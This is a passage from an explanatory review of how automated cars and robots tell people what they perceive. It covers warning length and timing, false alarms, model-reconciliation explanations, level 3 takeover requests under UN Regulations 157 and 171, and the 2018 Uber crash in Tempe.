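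In one drive, the word named the free lane, and in the other it named the side with the truck. Drivers responded slightly faster when it named the free lane (0.51 seconds compared with 0.55) and found the drive less demanding. But a word that names the free lane is an instruction, and a driver who follows it at once relies entirely on the car's perception. If the word names the hazard's side instead, the driver looks there and may notice that the car is wrong. The directional words were always correct, so the results don't show how many people would steer into an occupied lane on a mistaken "Left". Drivers also knew in advance which meaning applied, so a carmaker would have to choose one and keep to it.

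*Safety-Aware Evaluation of LLM-Generated Driver Intervention Messages through Multi-Task Risk Fusion* (2026) limits the messages that a language model writes for drivers to 15 words. Fifteen words take six seconds to speak, and a car at 60 mph covers about 160 metres in that time. A 15-word message would suit a warning about a queue far ahead, but it is much too long for a warning about the cyclist behind the hedge.

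#### When to wait or stay silent

An embodied AI can delay some messages, and others may not be worth saying. In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) had 41 people ride in a simulated driverless car while they watched the road or used a phone. On some rides, the car commented on every event as it happened. On others, it spoke at once about an approaching emergency vehicle, waited 20 seconds before mentioning a delay or a blocked drop-off point, and stayed silent about a pedestrian crossing, roadworks and a slight slowdown.

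On a seven-point scale, passengers rated the selective car as less interrupting (2.1 compared with 3.7) but also less useful (3.7 compared with 4.5). It was rated less useful because of the events it didn't mention. Delayed messages interrupted people less than immediate ones and were about as useful. Average trust was the same for both cars, although people who already trusted automated vehicles liked the selective car more.

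Several passengers disliked the silence because it left them unsure whether the car had noticed the pedestrian. If a car stays quiet about obvious hazards, a driver or passenger can't tell from its silence whether it has missed one. A very short acknowledgement would help, and so would a visual one, such as the head-up displays covered in the section on driving.

### Choosing which facts to state

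A person and a machine may differ about dozens of facts in a scene, most of them irrelevant to the current action. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for choosing which differences to mention. The method assumes that a machine's plan puzzles a person when they can think of a better one, given what they believe. The machine looks for the smallest set of corrections to the person's beliefs that would make its own plan the best available, and states only those. This is called model reconciliation, where a "model" is everything the person or the machine takes to be true about the situation, the goal and the effects of each action.

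Let *M*_h be the person's model, π the machine's plan and *E* a set of corrections. The machine chooses the smallest *E* for which

cost(π, *M*_h + *E*) = min cost(π′, *M*_h + *E*)

where the minimum covers every possible plan π′. In other words, once the person accepts the corrections, no other plan looks cheaper.

Suppose the woman in the kitchen asks for a drink, and the arm reaches past the mug for the glass. She thinks the mug is cold, the drawer is shut and the cereal box is out of the way, but the arm has recorded that the mug is hot, the drawer is open and the cereal box is in front of the glass. The table uses invented times to show how long she would expect each plan to take after each possible correction to her beliefs.

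| What the arm tells her | Bringing the mug | Bringing the glass | Best plan as she sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 seconds | 8 seconds | Mug |
| "The drawer is open" | 5 seconds | 8 seconds | Mug |
| "The cereal box is in front of the glass" | 5 seconds | 10 seconds | Mug |
| "The mug is hot" | 10 minutes, to let it cool | 8 seconds | Glass |

The robot says only "The mug is hot" because no other single fact explains what the arm is doing. Mentioning only the cereal box would make its choice look even stranger. If no single fact had been enough, the robot would have tried pairs of facts.

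Chakraborti and colleagues use the example of a wheeled robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its body before it moves, or it may topple over. A person who doesn't know this sees no reason for the robot to tuck in its arm. The person's model lacks three facts: moving requires a tucked arm, moving requires a lowered body, and tucking the arm also lowers the body. Telling the person the first fact is enough to explain the plan.

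#### Where the method falls short

The method assumes the machine already knows what the person believes, but a real machine has to estimate this from speech, control input and gaze. It also assumes the person can work out the best plan as well as the machine can. There may also be several smallest sets, and according to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), people do not find them equally valuable.

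A more serious problem for perceptual mismatches is that every correction moves the person's beliefs towards the machine's. The paper lets the person dispute an explanation, but the search for one is based on the assumption that the machine's model is right. If the temperature sensor is faulty, the smallest explanation is a single false statement. The arm could reduce this risk by reporting its evidence, for example "The gripper measures 60 degrees". The woman could then reply that she has just added cold water. Leaving out irrelevant facts is also risky, because if the arm is wrong about the drawer, nobody will find out until the drawer becomes relevant.

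Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested whether people explain things this way in an empirical study also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. Participants justified a robot's route through a disaster site to a teammate with an outdated map. Twelve people could write as much as they liked, and most of their explanations listed every difference between the maps. The researchers asked another ten to use as little information as possible, and they mostly gave only the differences needed to justify the route. People therefore explain things more briefly when communication is limited, as it is in a moving car, and may prefer a fuller account when it isn't.

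In a second experiment, 27 people judged whether the robot's routes were the best available and could give up a few points to get an explanation. Those who asked for one usually judged correctly. But about 40% of the time, people didn't ask even though the route looked inefficient on their own map. A machine that explains its actions only when asked would leave many of these mismatches uncorrected. The section on assistive robots describes how Besch and colleagues apply model reconciliation to a wheelchair robot's spoken explanations.

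### Showing or telling

Words work badly when the speaker and listener perceive different things, because they depend on shared reference points. *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) measured this effect with 164 pairs playing an online game. In each of ten rounds, the learner had eight seconds to steer a cartoon robot and collect objects worth between −10 and 10 points. The learner saw the objects as coloured shapes and had to work out which were valuable. The teacher saw the values, and after each round could either type a message or replay the round as a demonstration. Half the teachers could also see the learner's colours and shapes.

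| | Teacher sees the colours and shapes | Teacher sees only the values |
|---|---|---|
| Typed messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

The figures are average final scores. People who played without a teacher also averaged 59, so typed messages didn't raise the average score when the teacher couldn't see what the learner saw. These teachers wrote about locations and past moves instead, such as by praising the top left corner, which didn't help the learner know what to look for in the next round. Demonstrations worked equally well whether or not the teacher could see what the learner saw.

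Language's one advantage was its precision when both people saw the same colours and shapes. Typed messages then taught learners exactly which combination of colour and shape was worth most, while demonstrations gave them a broader but vaguer idea. Sumers and colleagues suggest demonstrating first and then using words for specific corrections.

This is a reason for a robot arm to point at the mug, or move its gripper slowly towards it, before saying anything about it. Pointing shows the woman which object the arm means, even if its software has the wrong name for it. The result applies less well to driving, because a car can't demonstrate a collision, and the game's teachers had plenty of time and were never wrong about the values.

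#### Choosing which picture to send

A robot can also show a remote operator what it sees, but a continuous video feed requires constant attention and a fast connection. *Learning Human Perception Dynamics for Informative Robot Communication* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for sending only the pictures likely to change the operator's mind. In the experiment, a simulated robot explored a maze while a person with an inaccurate map guided it. At each step, the robot could move or send a photograph taken in one of eight directions.

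To predict the effect of a photograph, the researchers recorded how more than 50 people edited their maps after seeing pictures from a robot. They then trained a neural network to estimate, for each square of the map, the probability that a person would add or remove a wall. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of changes from a picture. The robot's planning software weighed that number against progress towards the goal. In one case, a person's route passed an opening they didn't know about, and the robot stopped, turned and sent a picture of it.

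Ten people tried this robot and two others that streamed pictures continuously. They steered one of those two by hand and drew routes for the other to follow.

| Method | Data sent | Accuracy of the person's map |
|---|---|---|
| Steering by hand | 87 MB | 19% |
| Following a drawn route | 76 MB | 43% |
| Choosing which pictures to send | 2.25 MB | 49% |

Based on the paper's figure of 180 KB per picture, the new method needed about a dozen pictures instead of more than 400. Ten people are too few to establish that their maps were more accurate, but the method used far less data with no visible loss.

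The method rewards any change to the operator's map, right or wrong. If the network predicted that the operator would misjudge a distance and draw a wall in the wrong place, the formula would count that as information gained. A better version would reward only changes that bring the map closer to the robot's observations. The robot would also need a way to learn from the operator, because its own view was always correct in this maze but may not be elsewhere.

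### False alarms

Longer messages need earlier warnings, and earlier warnings are more often wrong because the situation has had less time to develop. Even a very good detector gives mostly false warnings when hazards are rare. Suppose a hazard is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and a detector catches 99% of hazards and gives a false alarm in 1% of the other checks. In 100,000 checks, it correctly warns of 99 of the 100 hazards and gives 999 false warnings. The proportion of warnings that are right is

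99 / (99 + 999) = 9%

If the car made a check every ten seconds, the driver would hear a false warning about every 17 minutes.

A designer can reduce false warnings by raising the threshold, so that the car warns only when it has stronger evidence. Suppose this lowers the detection rate to 90% and the false alarm rate to 0.1%.

| In 100,000 checks | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards missed | 1 | 10 |
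| False warnings | 999 | 100 |
| Warnings that are right | 9% | 47% |

The better threshold depends on how people react to the warnings. In the previous section's cost example, flagging was the best response at any probability between 1.25% and 16%, so a warning with a 9% chance of being right was worth giving. But that calculation was for a single warning and assumed that 80% of people would respond. If frequent false warnings reduced that share to 60%, the low threshold would prevent only 59 of the 100 hazards. The high threshold detects fewer hazards but would prevent 72 if people kept responding at 80%.

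Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, found that false alarms can entirely cancel the benefit of a warning. In their first experiment, 46 young drivers watched dashcam clips that all contained a hazard, and indicated which side it was on. Some clips included warning beeps, with no false alarms. Drivers responded about 0.4 seconds sooner with beeps half a second before the hazard began to develop than without beeps, and even beeps a tenth of a second late helped.

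In the second experiment, half the clips contained no hazard, and 48 other drivers heard beeps that were right either 80% or 50% of the time. Neither kind made the drivers faster or more accurate at detecting real hazards, even though 80% is far better than the 9% in the example.

The experiment probably overstates the problem for real cars. Participants were watching attentively and located 93% of the hazards, so the beeps could do little to help. They also heard at least 20 false alarms in one session. Song and Wolfe note that in studies with eight or fewer false alarms per session, people responded at similar rates even as the false alarm rate varied. In some simulator studies, drivers also braked faster with systems that gave false alarms more than 20% of the time. An unreliable warning may help a distracted driver more than someone already looking for hazards.

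A car could also give fewer unwanted warnings by leaving out hazards the driver seems to have noticed. But it would judge what the driver has noticed from their gaze, and its errors would make it omit some warnings the driver needed.

### When a convincing explanation is wrong

People ignore a machine that is often wrong, but a good explanation may also lead them to believe a machine when it is wrong. This risk is greatest when they can't check what the machine perceives, as with a driver who can't see past the hedge.

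*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) put people in a similar position. Without seeing a photograph, participants read a question about it, along with a vision-language model's answer and explanation, and judged whether the answer was right. In one example, a model wrongly answered that a picture showed noon, citing a clock on a building and the angle of the shadows. The explanation sounds plausible but doesn't include the time on the clock.

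The researchers calculated two scores for each explanation. The first is the share of its details that a second AI model confirmed by turning the explanation into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the picture contains a clock, and checking them against the photograph. The second measures how well the explanation rules out other possible answers. In one set of questions, showing people the product of the two scores raised the accuracy of their judgements by 11.1 percentage points compared with the explanation alone, and reduced how often they believed a wrong answer by 15.4 points. Random scores did not produce this gain, so it came from the information in the real scores.

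An embodied AI could run a similar check before it speaks, preferably against a different sensor. But people in the experiment had time to read and think, which a driver may not have.

#### Showing evidence and stating uncertainty

Explanations that point to specific evidence may be less misleading than general summaries. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people received explanations that quoted the relevant passages and described how they affected the AI's verdict. These people did not rely on wrong advice any more than people who got no explanation. Earlier studies had found that general summaries could persuade people of false conclusions. However, cherry-picked evidence could still be highly persuasive, according to the thesis.

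Model reconciliation is open to the same criticism, because it selects the facts that make the machine's plan look best. In the kitchen example, it left out the cereal box, which counted against the arm's choice. That omission was harmless, but leaving out a reading of 20 degrees from a second temperature sensor would not be. When the machine's sensors disagree, it should report the conflict even if the shortest explanation doesn't need it.

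Raw evidence also has to be readable. Few drivers could interpret a cloud of lidar points, so the car would do better to mark the spot on a picture of the road, as Amershi and colleagues suggest, or to tell the driver that only one sensor has detected the cyclist.

If there isn't time for that, the machine can at least state its uncertainty. "Possible cyclist, right" takes 1.2 seconds to speak, and is more accurate than "Cyclist, right" when the detector's warnings are right 9% of the time. But the wording has to match the real error rate. He et al. found that people judged answers more accurately when the scores were better calibrated, while changing the name of a score made almost no difference. If a car said "possible" before every warning, its driver couldn't tell a weak detection from a strong one.

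## Driving: passing control between car and driver

Level 3 automation depends on takeover requests that leave drivers enough time to work out what is happening on the road.

### A level 3 handover, second by second

The main international rules for these handovers are in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum where governments agree on vehicle rules. The regulation covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

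Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h on such a road and detects roadworks ahead that it can't handle. The driver is watching a film on the dashboard screen.

| Time after the request | What the car does | What the driver does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Gives a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both, and stops the film | Looks up |
| 1 to 4 seconds | Keeps driving, perhaps more slowly | Reaches for the wheel and starts to take in the road |
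| 4 seconds at the latest | Strengthens the warning and includes a signal the driver can feel | Makes a first deliberate movement of the wheel or brake, if all goes well |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begins to stop with its hazard lights on if nobody has responded | Can still take over |
| About 17 seconds | Comes to a standstill | |

The driver's times are typical values, and the car's come from the regulation. The last row assumes that the car brakes at 4 m/s², the most it should normally aim for during this fallback action, which UN rules call a minimum risk manoeuvre.

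The driver can take control by pressing the off switch with their hands on the wheel, or by steering, braking or accelerating firmly enough to override the system. During a takeover request, taking hold of the wheel is also enough if the car confirms that the driver is attentive. Emergency braking must stay available after the transfer, and the car may keep correcting the steering for a while as it gradually reduces its help.

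If nobody responds, the car covers about 280 metres in the first ten seconds and another 96 while it brakes. From 130 km/h, the whole sequence takes 19 seconds and about 520 metres. The car can manage this when it knows about a limit in advance, such as its motorway exit, because the regulation requires a request early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. But an unexpected obstacle, such as a load that falls off a lorry, may be only 80 metres away when the car detects it, so the car has to brake or swerve by itself while the driver is still looking up.

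The car also has to check throughout the journey that the driver could respond. It must find at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, in the previous 30 seconds. If it can't, it warns the driver at once, and if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it makes a takeover request. None of this helps in a silent failure, because nothing triggers a takeover request when the car hasn't detected that it has reached its limit.

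### How long drivers take

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on handovers. It measures takeover time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%.

One analysis of 520 takeover cases from earlier research found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Four manufacturers' records of 1,143 takeovers in real cars show shorter times, with averages between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. Those drivers were probably test staff watching the road, so their times may not apply to someone absorbed in a film.

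The review's examples show how much the situation matters.

| Driver and situation | Average takeover time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Young, no other task, light traffic | 2.58 seconds | 0.97 |
| Young, on the phone, light traffic | 2.76 seconds | 0.88 |
| Young, no other task, heavy traffic | 3.52 seconds | 1.17 |
| Young, reading, light traffic | 3.61 seconds | 1.79 |
| Older, reading, light traffic | 4.33 seconds | 1.84 |

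The phone call added about 0.2 seconds, and heavy traffic added 0.9. The reading times come from a different experiment with a less urgent situation, which may partly explain why they are longer.

Averages also don't show how long the slowest drivers take. Most people respond fairly quickly, but a few take far longer. If the older readers' times follow a lognormal distribution, a common curve with this kind of long tail, about 8% would need more than 7 seconds and about 1% more than 10.

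Experiments often use a time budget of seven seconds between the request to take over and the point where the automation reaches its limit. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that this leaves drivers with a poor grasp of the situation. The studies they compare recommend between 5 and 15 seconds, depending on the driver and the road.

They propose a budget that adapts to both, in which the car would predict the driver's takeover time and add a buffer. In the studies with enough data, the takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds, and the recommended budget was an average of 6.00 seconds longer. The driver therefore needs most of the budget after the first input, to steady the car and deal with whatever caused the request. The total of 8.65 seconds fits within Regulation 157's ten seconds, but leaves little spare time for a driver who is much slower than average.

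Drivers who are asked to take over very early may see nothing wrong and treat the request as a false alarm, and beyond some point, extra time does not make the handover safer. An adaptive time budget also requires a good prediction from a car that may have only just detected the problem.

### Why hands on the wheel prove little

A quick response can mean that the driver is rushed. In one experiment in the review, drivers responded after 2.10 seconds when they had 5 seconds to take over, and after 2.89 seconds when they had 7. Drivers with less time tend to take over faster but drive worse, because they act before they have looked properly.

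The time at which drivers put their hands back on the wheel is even less informative. Liang and colleagues leave it out of their definition of takeover time and cite two studies in which it hardly varied between scenarios, perhaps because reaching for the wheel is largely a reflex. If drivers reach for it about as fast on an empty road as beside a lane closure, the movement doesn't show whether they have noticed the closure.

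Regulation 157 therefore adds a test of attention. The car can treat a driver as attentive if they look mainly at the road ahead, look at the mirrors, or move their head in a way that shows they are mainly attending to driving. This rules out a driver who grabs the wheel while still watching the film, but the test can't establish what a driver has understood. The simulator study by Biswas and colleagues suggested that people can look at something without noticing it, so a driver could pass the test and still miss a worker beside the cones.

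In a better handover, the car would also tell the driver what it has detected. "Roadworks, right lane closed" takes about two seconds to say and gives the driver the fact they need most. The car could then watch for a fitting response, such as a glance to the right or a move to the left, and keep supporting the driver until it detects one.

### The car detects a hazard that the driver misses

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows what can happen when a car detects something and does not alert the person supposed to be supervising it. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. An operator sat behind the wheel to step in if the automation failed. The NTSB reconstructed the final seconds in its 2019 report.

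| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar detected her as an unknown object, which the system assumed was stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle, outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the path and planned to steer around her |
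| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle fully in the path, could no longer steer around her, and began a one-second delay before acting |
| 0.2 | The delay ended, and the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car |

The operator had been looking down at a phone and looked back at the road about a second before the impact. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor.

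The car detected Herzberg early but did not recognise the danger for more than four seconds. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving across the road. It also could not classify anyone away from a crossing as a pedestrian.

An earlier alert might have helped. If the car had alerted the operator 5.2 seconds before the impact and she had taken the average 2.7 seconds to respond, the car, travelling at 44 mph, would still have been about 50 metres from Herzberg. Hard braking could have stopped it in under 30 metres. An alert 2.6 seconds before the impact, when the system first registered a bicycle, would have been too late for an operator with an average response time.

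But at 5.2 seconds, the system had registered only an unknown object outside its path. If it had alerted the operator to every such object, most alerts would have been false, and the operator might soon have ignored them. The repeated changes in classification would have been a better trigger. If the car keeps reclassifying an object close to the road, it hasn't reliably identified it, which is a good reason to slow down and flag the object even before predicting a collision.

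The one-second delay is harder to defend. Uber had added it because false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason. During the delay, the system deferred to the operator without flagging the hazard it had detected, whereas the Waymo in Austin at least stopped and asked someone. An immediate alert would not have caused any needless braking, though with 1.2 seconds left it would probably have come too late to prevent this collision.

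Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers level 2 cars, prohibits an active driver assistance system from switching off or suppressing emergency braking. A separate braking system gives the car another chance to respond when the main software misreads the scene, though it can still miss a pedestrian.

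### The driver sees what the car has missed

In a silent failure, the car gives no takeover request, so the driver has to notice the problem. A display of what the car detects could make its mistakes visible. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with 48 drivers in a moving simulator.

The simulated car drove at level 2. Each person drove with one of four displays on the windscreen view:

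- no extra information
- coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, such as blue for pedestrians and red for vehicles
- a green line showing the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds, with a shaded area for stopping
- both the boxes and the path

Half the drivers in each group drove by day and half at night. During one drive, each driver met six silent failures, in which the car missed a hazard and gave no alarm. Three of the hazards were in plain view, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light, and three were hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle. Each time, the display left out the hazard's box, showed a planned path that ran through the hazard, or both.

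After each event, the drivers rated their awareness of the situation, their trust in the car and how safe they had felt.

| Display | Effect on awareness, compared with no display | Effect on trust, compared with no display |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.61 points higher | No clear difference |
| Planned path | No clear difference | 15.5 points higher |
| Both | No clear difference | 20.8 points higher |

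Awareness scores went up to 7 and averaged 5.2, while trust scores ranged from 0 to 91 and averaged 45.7. Awareness was also 0.45 points higher with boxes alone than with boxes and the path together. Wang and colleagues suggest that the combined display may have been too cluttered. None of the displays clearly changed how safe drivers felt.

#### Did the displays improve takeovers?

Drivers took over successfully in 186 of the 218 events in the paper's summary, and the type of display had no clear overall effect on their success. The researchers then used a statistical model to separate indirect effects, which came through awareness, from direct effects, which did not. In that model, the boxes raised awareness by 0.84 units and each unit raised the measure of takeover success by 0.51, so the boxes' indirect effect was 0.84 × 0.51 = 0.43. The indirect effects of the path (0.33) and the combined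 display (0.21) were smaller. All three indirect effects were statistically significant, but the direct effects were not.

This evidence is weaker than it may seem because drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew whether they had avoided the hazard. Someone who had just braked in time might report higher awareness because of that success. The paper acknowledges that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings. The study also had only 12 people per display and a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the displays, so it could easily have missed a direct benefit.

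Light and visibility mattered much more. The odds of a successful takeover at night were about a fifteenth of those by day, and drivers who did take over at night had about 0.6 seconds less to spare. The odds of success were about nine times higher for hazards in plain view than for hidden ones. The paper's tables show lower awareness ratings at night than by day, but its discussion reports higher ratings at night and attributes them to extra vigilance.

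Showing the planned path made drivers trust the car more, even though it had just missed a hazard, and did not clearly make them better at taking over. The rise in trust is a reason for caution, because a carmaker that judged displays by customers' trust might choose the path over the boxes, which did more for drivers' awareness.

#### How a missing box reveals a missed pedestrian

Suppose a pedestrian steps out between two parked cars, and the windscreen shows a red box around each parked car but none around the pedestrian. A driver who notices the pedestrian can tell that their own car may not have detected them, and can brake without waiting to see whether it slows down. If the windscreen also shows the planned path running through the pedestrian, the driver knows that the car is not set to avoid them.

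The method reveals that the car has missed a pedestrian, but only to a driver who is already looking at the pedestrian. A driver who uses the boxes to find hazards would do worst, because the boxes would draw their attention to the parked cars. While the pedestrian is still hidden, a missing box doesn't indicate a failure, since neither the car nor the driver could be expected to see them. The planned path may be more useful then, because it can show that the car isn't slowing down for a place where someone could step out.

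People also notice an absence more easily when they expect one. The drivers had practised with a silent failure and then met six in a single drive. On real roads, a driver might see thousands of correct boxes before one is missing, and might have stopped checking by then. The participants were 23 to 42 years old and already familiar with driver assistance, so the results may not apply to older or less experienced drivers.

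When the driver does brake, the car should treat this as evidence that it has missed something. Some UN rules have a similar effect, though they don't require the car to make that inference. Under Regulation 171, a level 2 car must give way to a driver who brakes harder than it does, and must not resume control of its speed until the driver takes a separate action. This stops the car from accelerating again towards a pedestrian it still hasn't detected. But after the driver presses the accelerator, the car resumes control of its speed automatically.

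### The driver takes over by mistake

A driver can also take over because they have misread the road. Someone who looks up from a film might see brake lights ahead and swerve into the next lane, not realising that the car is already slowing down and that a lorry has stopped in that lane.

Hurried drivers do make such errors. In the simulator study by Arabian and colleagues, some made a wrong first turn of the wheel. The experiment by Wang and colleagues can't show how much harm a needless takeover does, because the simulator paused when anyone took over outside the planned failures, then resumed from the same point.

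Regulation 157 generally gives the driver priority over the car. According to its introduction, the driver can override the system at any time, but paragraph 6.3.6 allows the car to reduce or suppress a driver's input on any control if it has detected an imminent collision risk caused by that input. The car may also delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre until the risk has passed.

An imminent collision risk is one that the car could not avoid by braking at less than 5 m/s². For a stationary obstacle straight ahead, this gives a distance of

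*d* = *v*² / (2 × 5)

where *v* is the speed in metres per second. At 100 km/h, *d* is 77 metres, which the car covers in 2.8 seconds. If the driver steers towards a stopped lorry 60 metres away, the car may therefore resist or block the movement. If the lorry is 120 metres away, the exception does not yet apply, and the car has to let the driver steer.

The exception lets the car override the driver only when little time remains for anything else, and it depends entirely on what the car has detected. If the lorry is a false detection and the driver is steering around a real obstacle that the car has missed, blocking the wheel could cause a crash. The paragraph allows the car to intervene but does not require it to, so a carmaker could require two kinds of sensor to detect the hazard before the car blocks the driver's steering.

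A driver who mistakes the shadow of a bridge for an obstacle can brake hard in fast traffic, and the car normally has to let them. This is reasonable because the car can't distinguish a driver who brakes for no reason from one who has seen something it missed. The car can still reduce the danger by warning the traffic behind and telling the driver that it detects a clear road.

### When both of them steer

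Between obeying the driver and blocking them, a car can push back through the steering wheel. Under coupled control, if the driver and the car's motor each pull the wheel towards a preferred angle like a spring, it settles at

θ = (*k*_c θ_c + *k*_d θ_d) / (*k*_c + *k*_d)

Here θ_c and θ_d are the car's and the driver's target angles, and *k*_c and *k*_d are how stiffly each holds the wheel. The formula leaves out the force from the tyres.

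This is a weighted average, so it has the same flaw as the blended commands described earlier. If the car pulls 10 degrees to the right around an obstacle and the driver pulls 10 degrees to the left with equal stiffness, the wheel stays in the middle.

The force that the driver feels can reveal the disagreement before the car reaches the obstacle. The motor's torque on the wheel is

τ = *k*_c(θ_c − θ)

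With a stiffness of 0.5 newton metres per degree, the torque in this example is 5 newton metres to the right. On a wheel with a radius of 19 centimetres, this feels like a pull of about 26 newtons at the rim, roughly the weight of a 2.7-kilogram bag. A larger disagreement produces a stronger pull, and the direction of the pull shows which way the car would steer. The driver feels this without having to look at a screen.

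A pull on the steering wheel doesn't convey the reason for it. A pull to the right could mean that there is a cyclist on the left, that the car has misread a lane marking, or that it is following the navigation route. A driver who doesn't know the reason may resist a correct warning or follow a mistaken one. A short pulse with a word such as "Cyclist" would be clearer than a steady pull and would leave the driver in control of the steering.

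Regulation 171 lets a level 2 car resist the driver's steering, but the driver must be able to override it with no more than 50 newtons of force, about what it takes to hold up a 5-kilogram weight. For level 3 cars, Regulation 157 lets the manufacturer set the threshold, but it must include both a force and a duration, and vary with signs of whether the driver is attentive. The car can therefore give more weight to steering input from a driver who is watching the road than from one who has knocked the wheel while reaching for a drink.

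The end of a conflict can be dangerous too. If the motor lets go while the driver is pulling hard against it, the wheel may swing the way the driver is pulling. At 100 km/h, an extra 10 degrees on the wheel can move a car roughly a metre sideways within a second. The motor should therefore ease off over a moment, unless the driver needs full control immediately to avoid something.

### Rules for level 2 and for wider automation

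The two UN regulations differ mainly in how much they require of the driver. The level 2 figures below come from the original version of Regulation 171.

| | Level 2 (Regulation 171) | Level 3 (Regulation 157) |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's task | Supervise all the time | Be ready to respond to a request |
| What the car monitors | Hands and gaze | Presence, seat belt and signs of availability |
| First warning | After 5 seconds of looking away | As soon as the driver seems unavailable |
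| Steering override | At most 50 newtons | A threshold that varies with attention |
| If the driver does not respond | The car warns more strongly, then stops | The car stops, normally after at least 10 seconds |

A driver who looks away in a level 2 car gets a first warning within 5 seconds, a stronger one within another 3, and an instruction to take control within 5 more. The car must begin to stop no later than 10 seconds after the first stronger warning. If it uses all the time allowed, it begins to stop 18 seconds after the driver looks away, and at 100 km/h it travels 500 metres in that time. A silent failure could begin and end within those 18 seconds.

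UNECE acknowledges in the regulation's introduction that monitoring can detect physical signs of disengagement but can't directly assess whether a driver is mentally engaged. It also warns that drivers supervise less as a system improves, because they come to expect it to work.

In June 2026, governments adopted a new version of Regulation 171, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), the draft would allow periods of hands-free driving and let the car start manoeuvres by itself on roads other than motorways. It would also strengthen driver monitoring. Norway's representative welcomed the better monitoring but worried that the other changes would bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. China's representative asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe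 enough.

In hands-off driving, the driver also can't feel the car pull through the wheel, so the car has to rely on sight and sound to signal that it perceives the scene differently.

#### The UN's wider rules

The same June session adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. They require a system to drive at least as well as a competent human (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must also monitor their cars after sale and record safety data. This data could help investigators find out what a car had detected when it disagreed with a driver.

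According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely less on fixed tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars in use, and its safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe enough). This has an advantage, since no list of tests could cover every way a car and a driver might perceive a road differently. But how well such mismatches are handled then depends on how thoroughly the manufacturer looks for them and how critically the authorities review its safety case.

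The rules take two legal forms. The first is a UN regulation for countries that approve vehicles under a 1958 agreement. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives these countries six months to object, so the regulation can't take effect before late January 2027, although UN News expected the new rules to take effect within about a month. The regulation will fail if more than a fifth of the countries object. The second is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member is expected to start incorporating such a regulation into its national rules, but can decline if it gives the reason in writing.

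#### China's mandatory standards

China has adopted a mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, for level 3 and level 4 vehicles, replacing a recommended standard from 2024. From 1 July 2027, level 3 cars must be able to monitor whether the driver is ready to take over, as China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports. The standard also covers how the car informs its user and, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026), remote assistance.

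China's representative told the UN forum that the national rules build on the global draft and add more detailed provisions. A separate mandatory standard for combined driver assistance takes effect six months earlier, on 1 January 2027 (People's Daily Online's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026)).

The requirement to monitor readiness does not address the hardest question, which is whether the driver understands why the car is handing over control. A camera can establish that the driver is awake and facing forwards, but a driver can be ready to take the wheel without knowing the reason for the handover.

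### Where level 3 stands

Few people have been able to buy a car that makes these takeover requests. Mercedes-Benz began selling level 3 in Germany in 2022, and BMW followed in 2024. The systems were expensive and worked only on some motorways, at up to 95 km/h in the Mercedes and 60 km/h in the BMW. In 2026, both companies left level 3 out of the updated versions of their flagship saloons and concentrated on level 2.

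That retreat makes silent failures a more important kind of mismatch, because more drivers will have to notice them. A level 2 car can help on many more roads, including city streets with pedestrians and cyclists, but the driver has to catch its errors without a guaranteed ten seconds' notice. There is still little evidence on how well displays help drivers notice silent failures.

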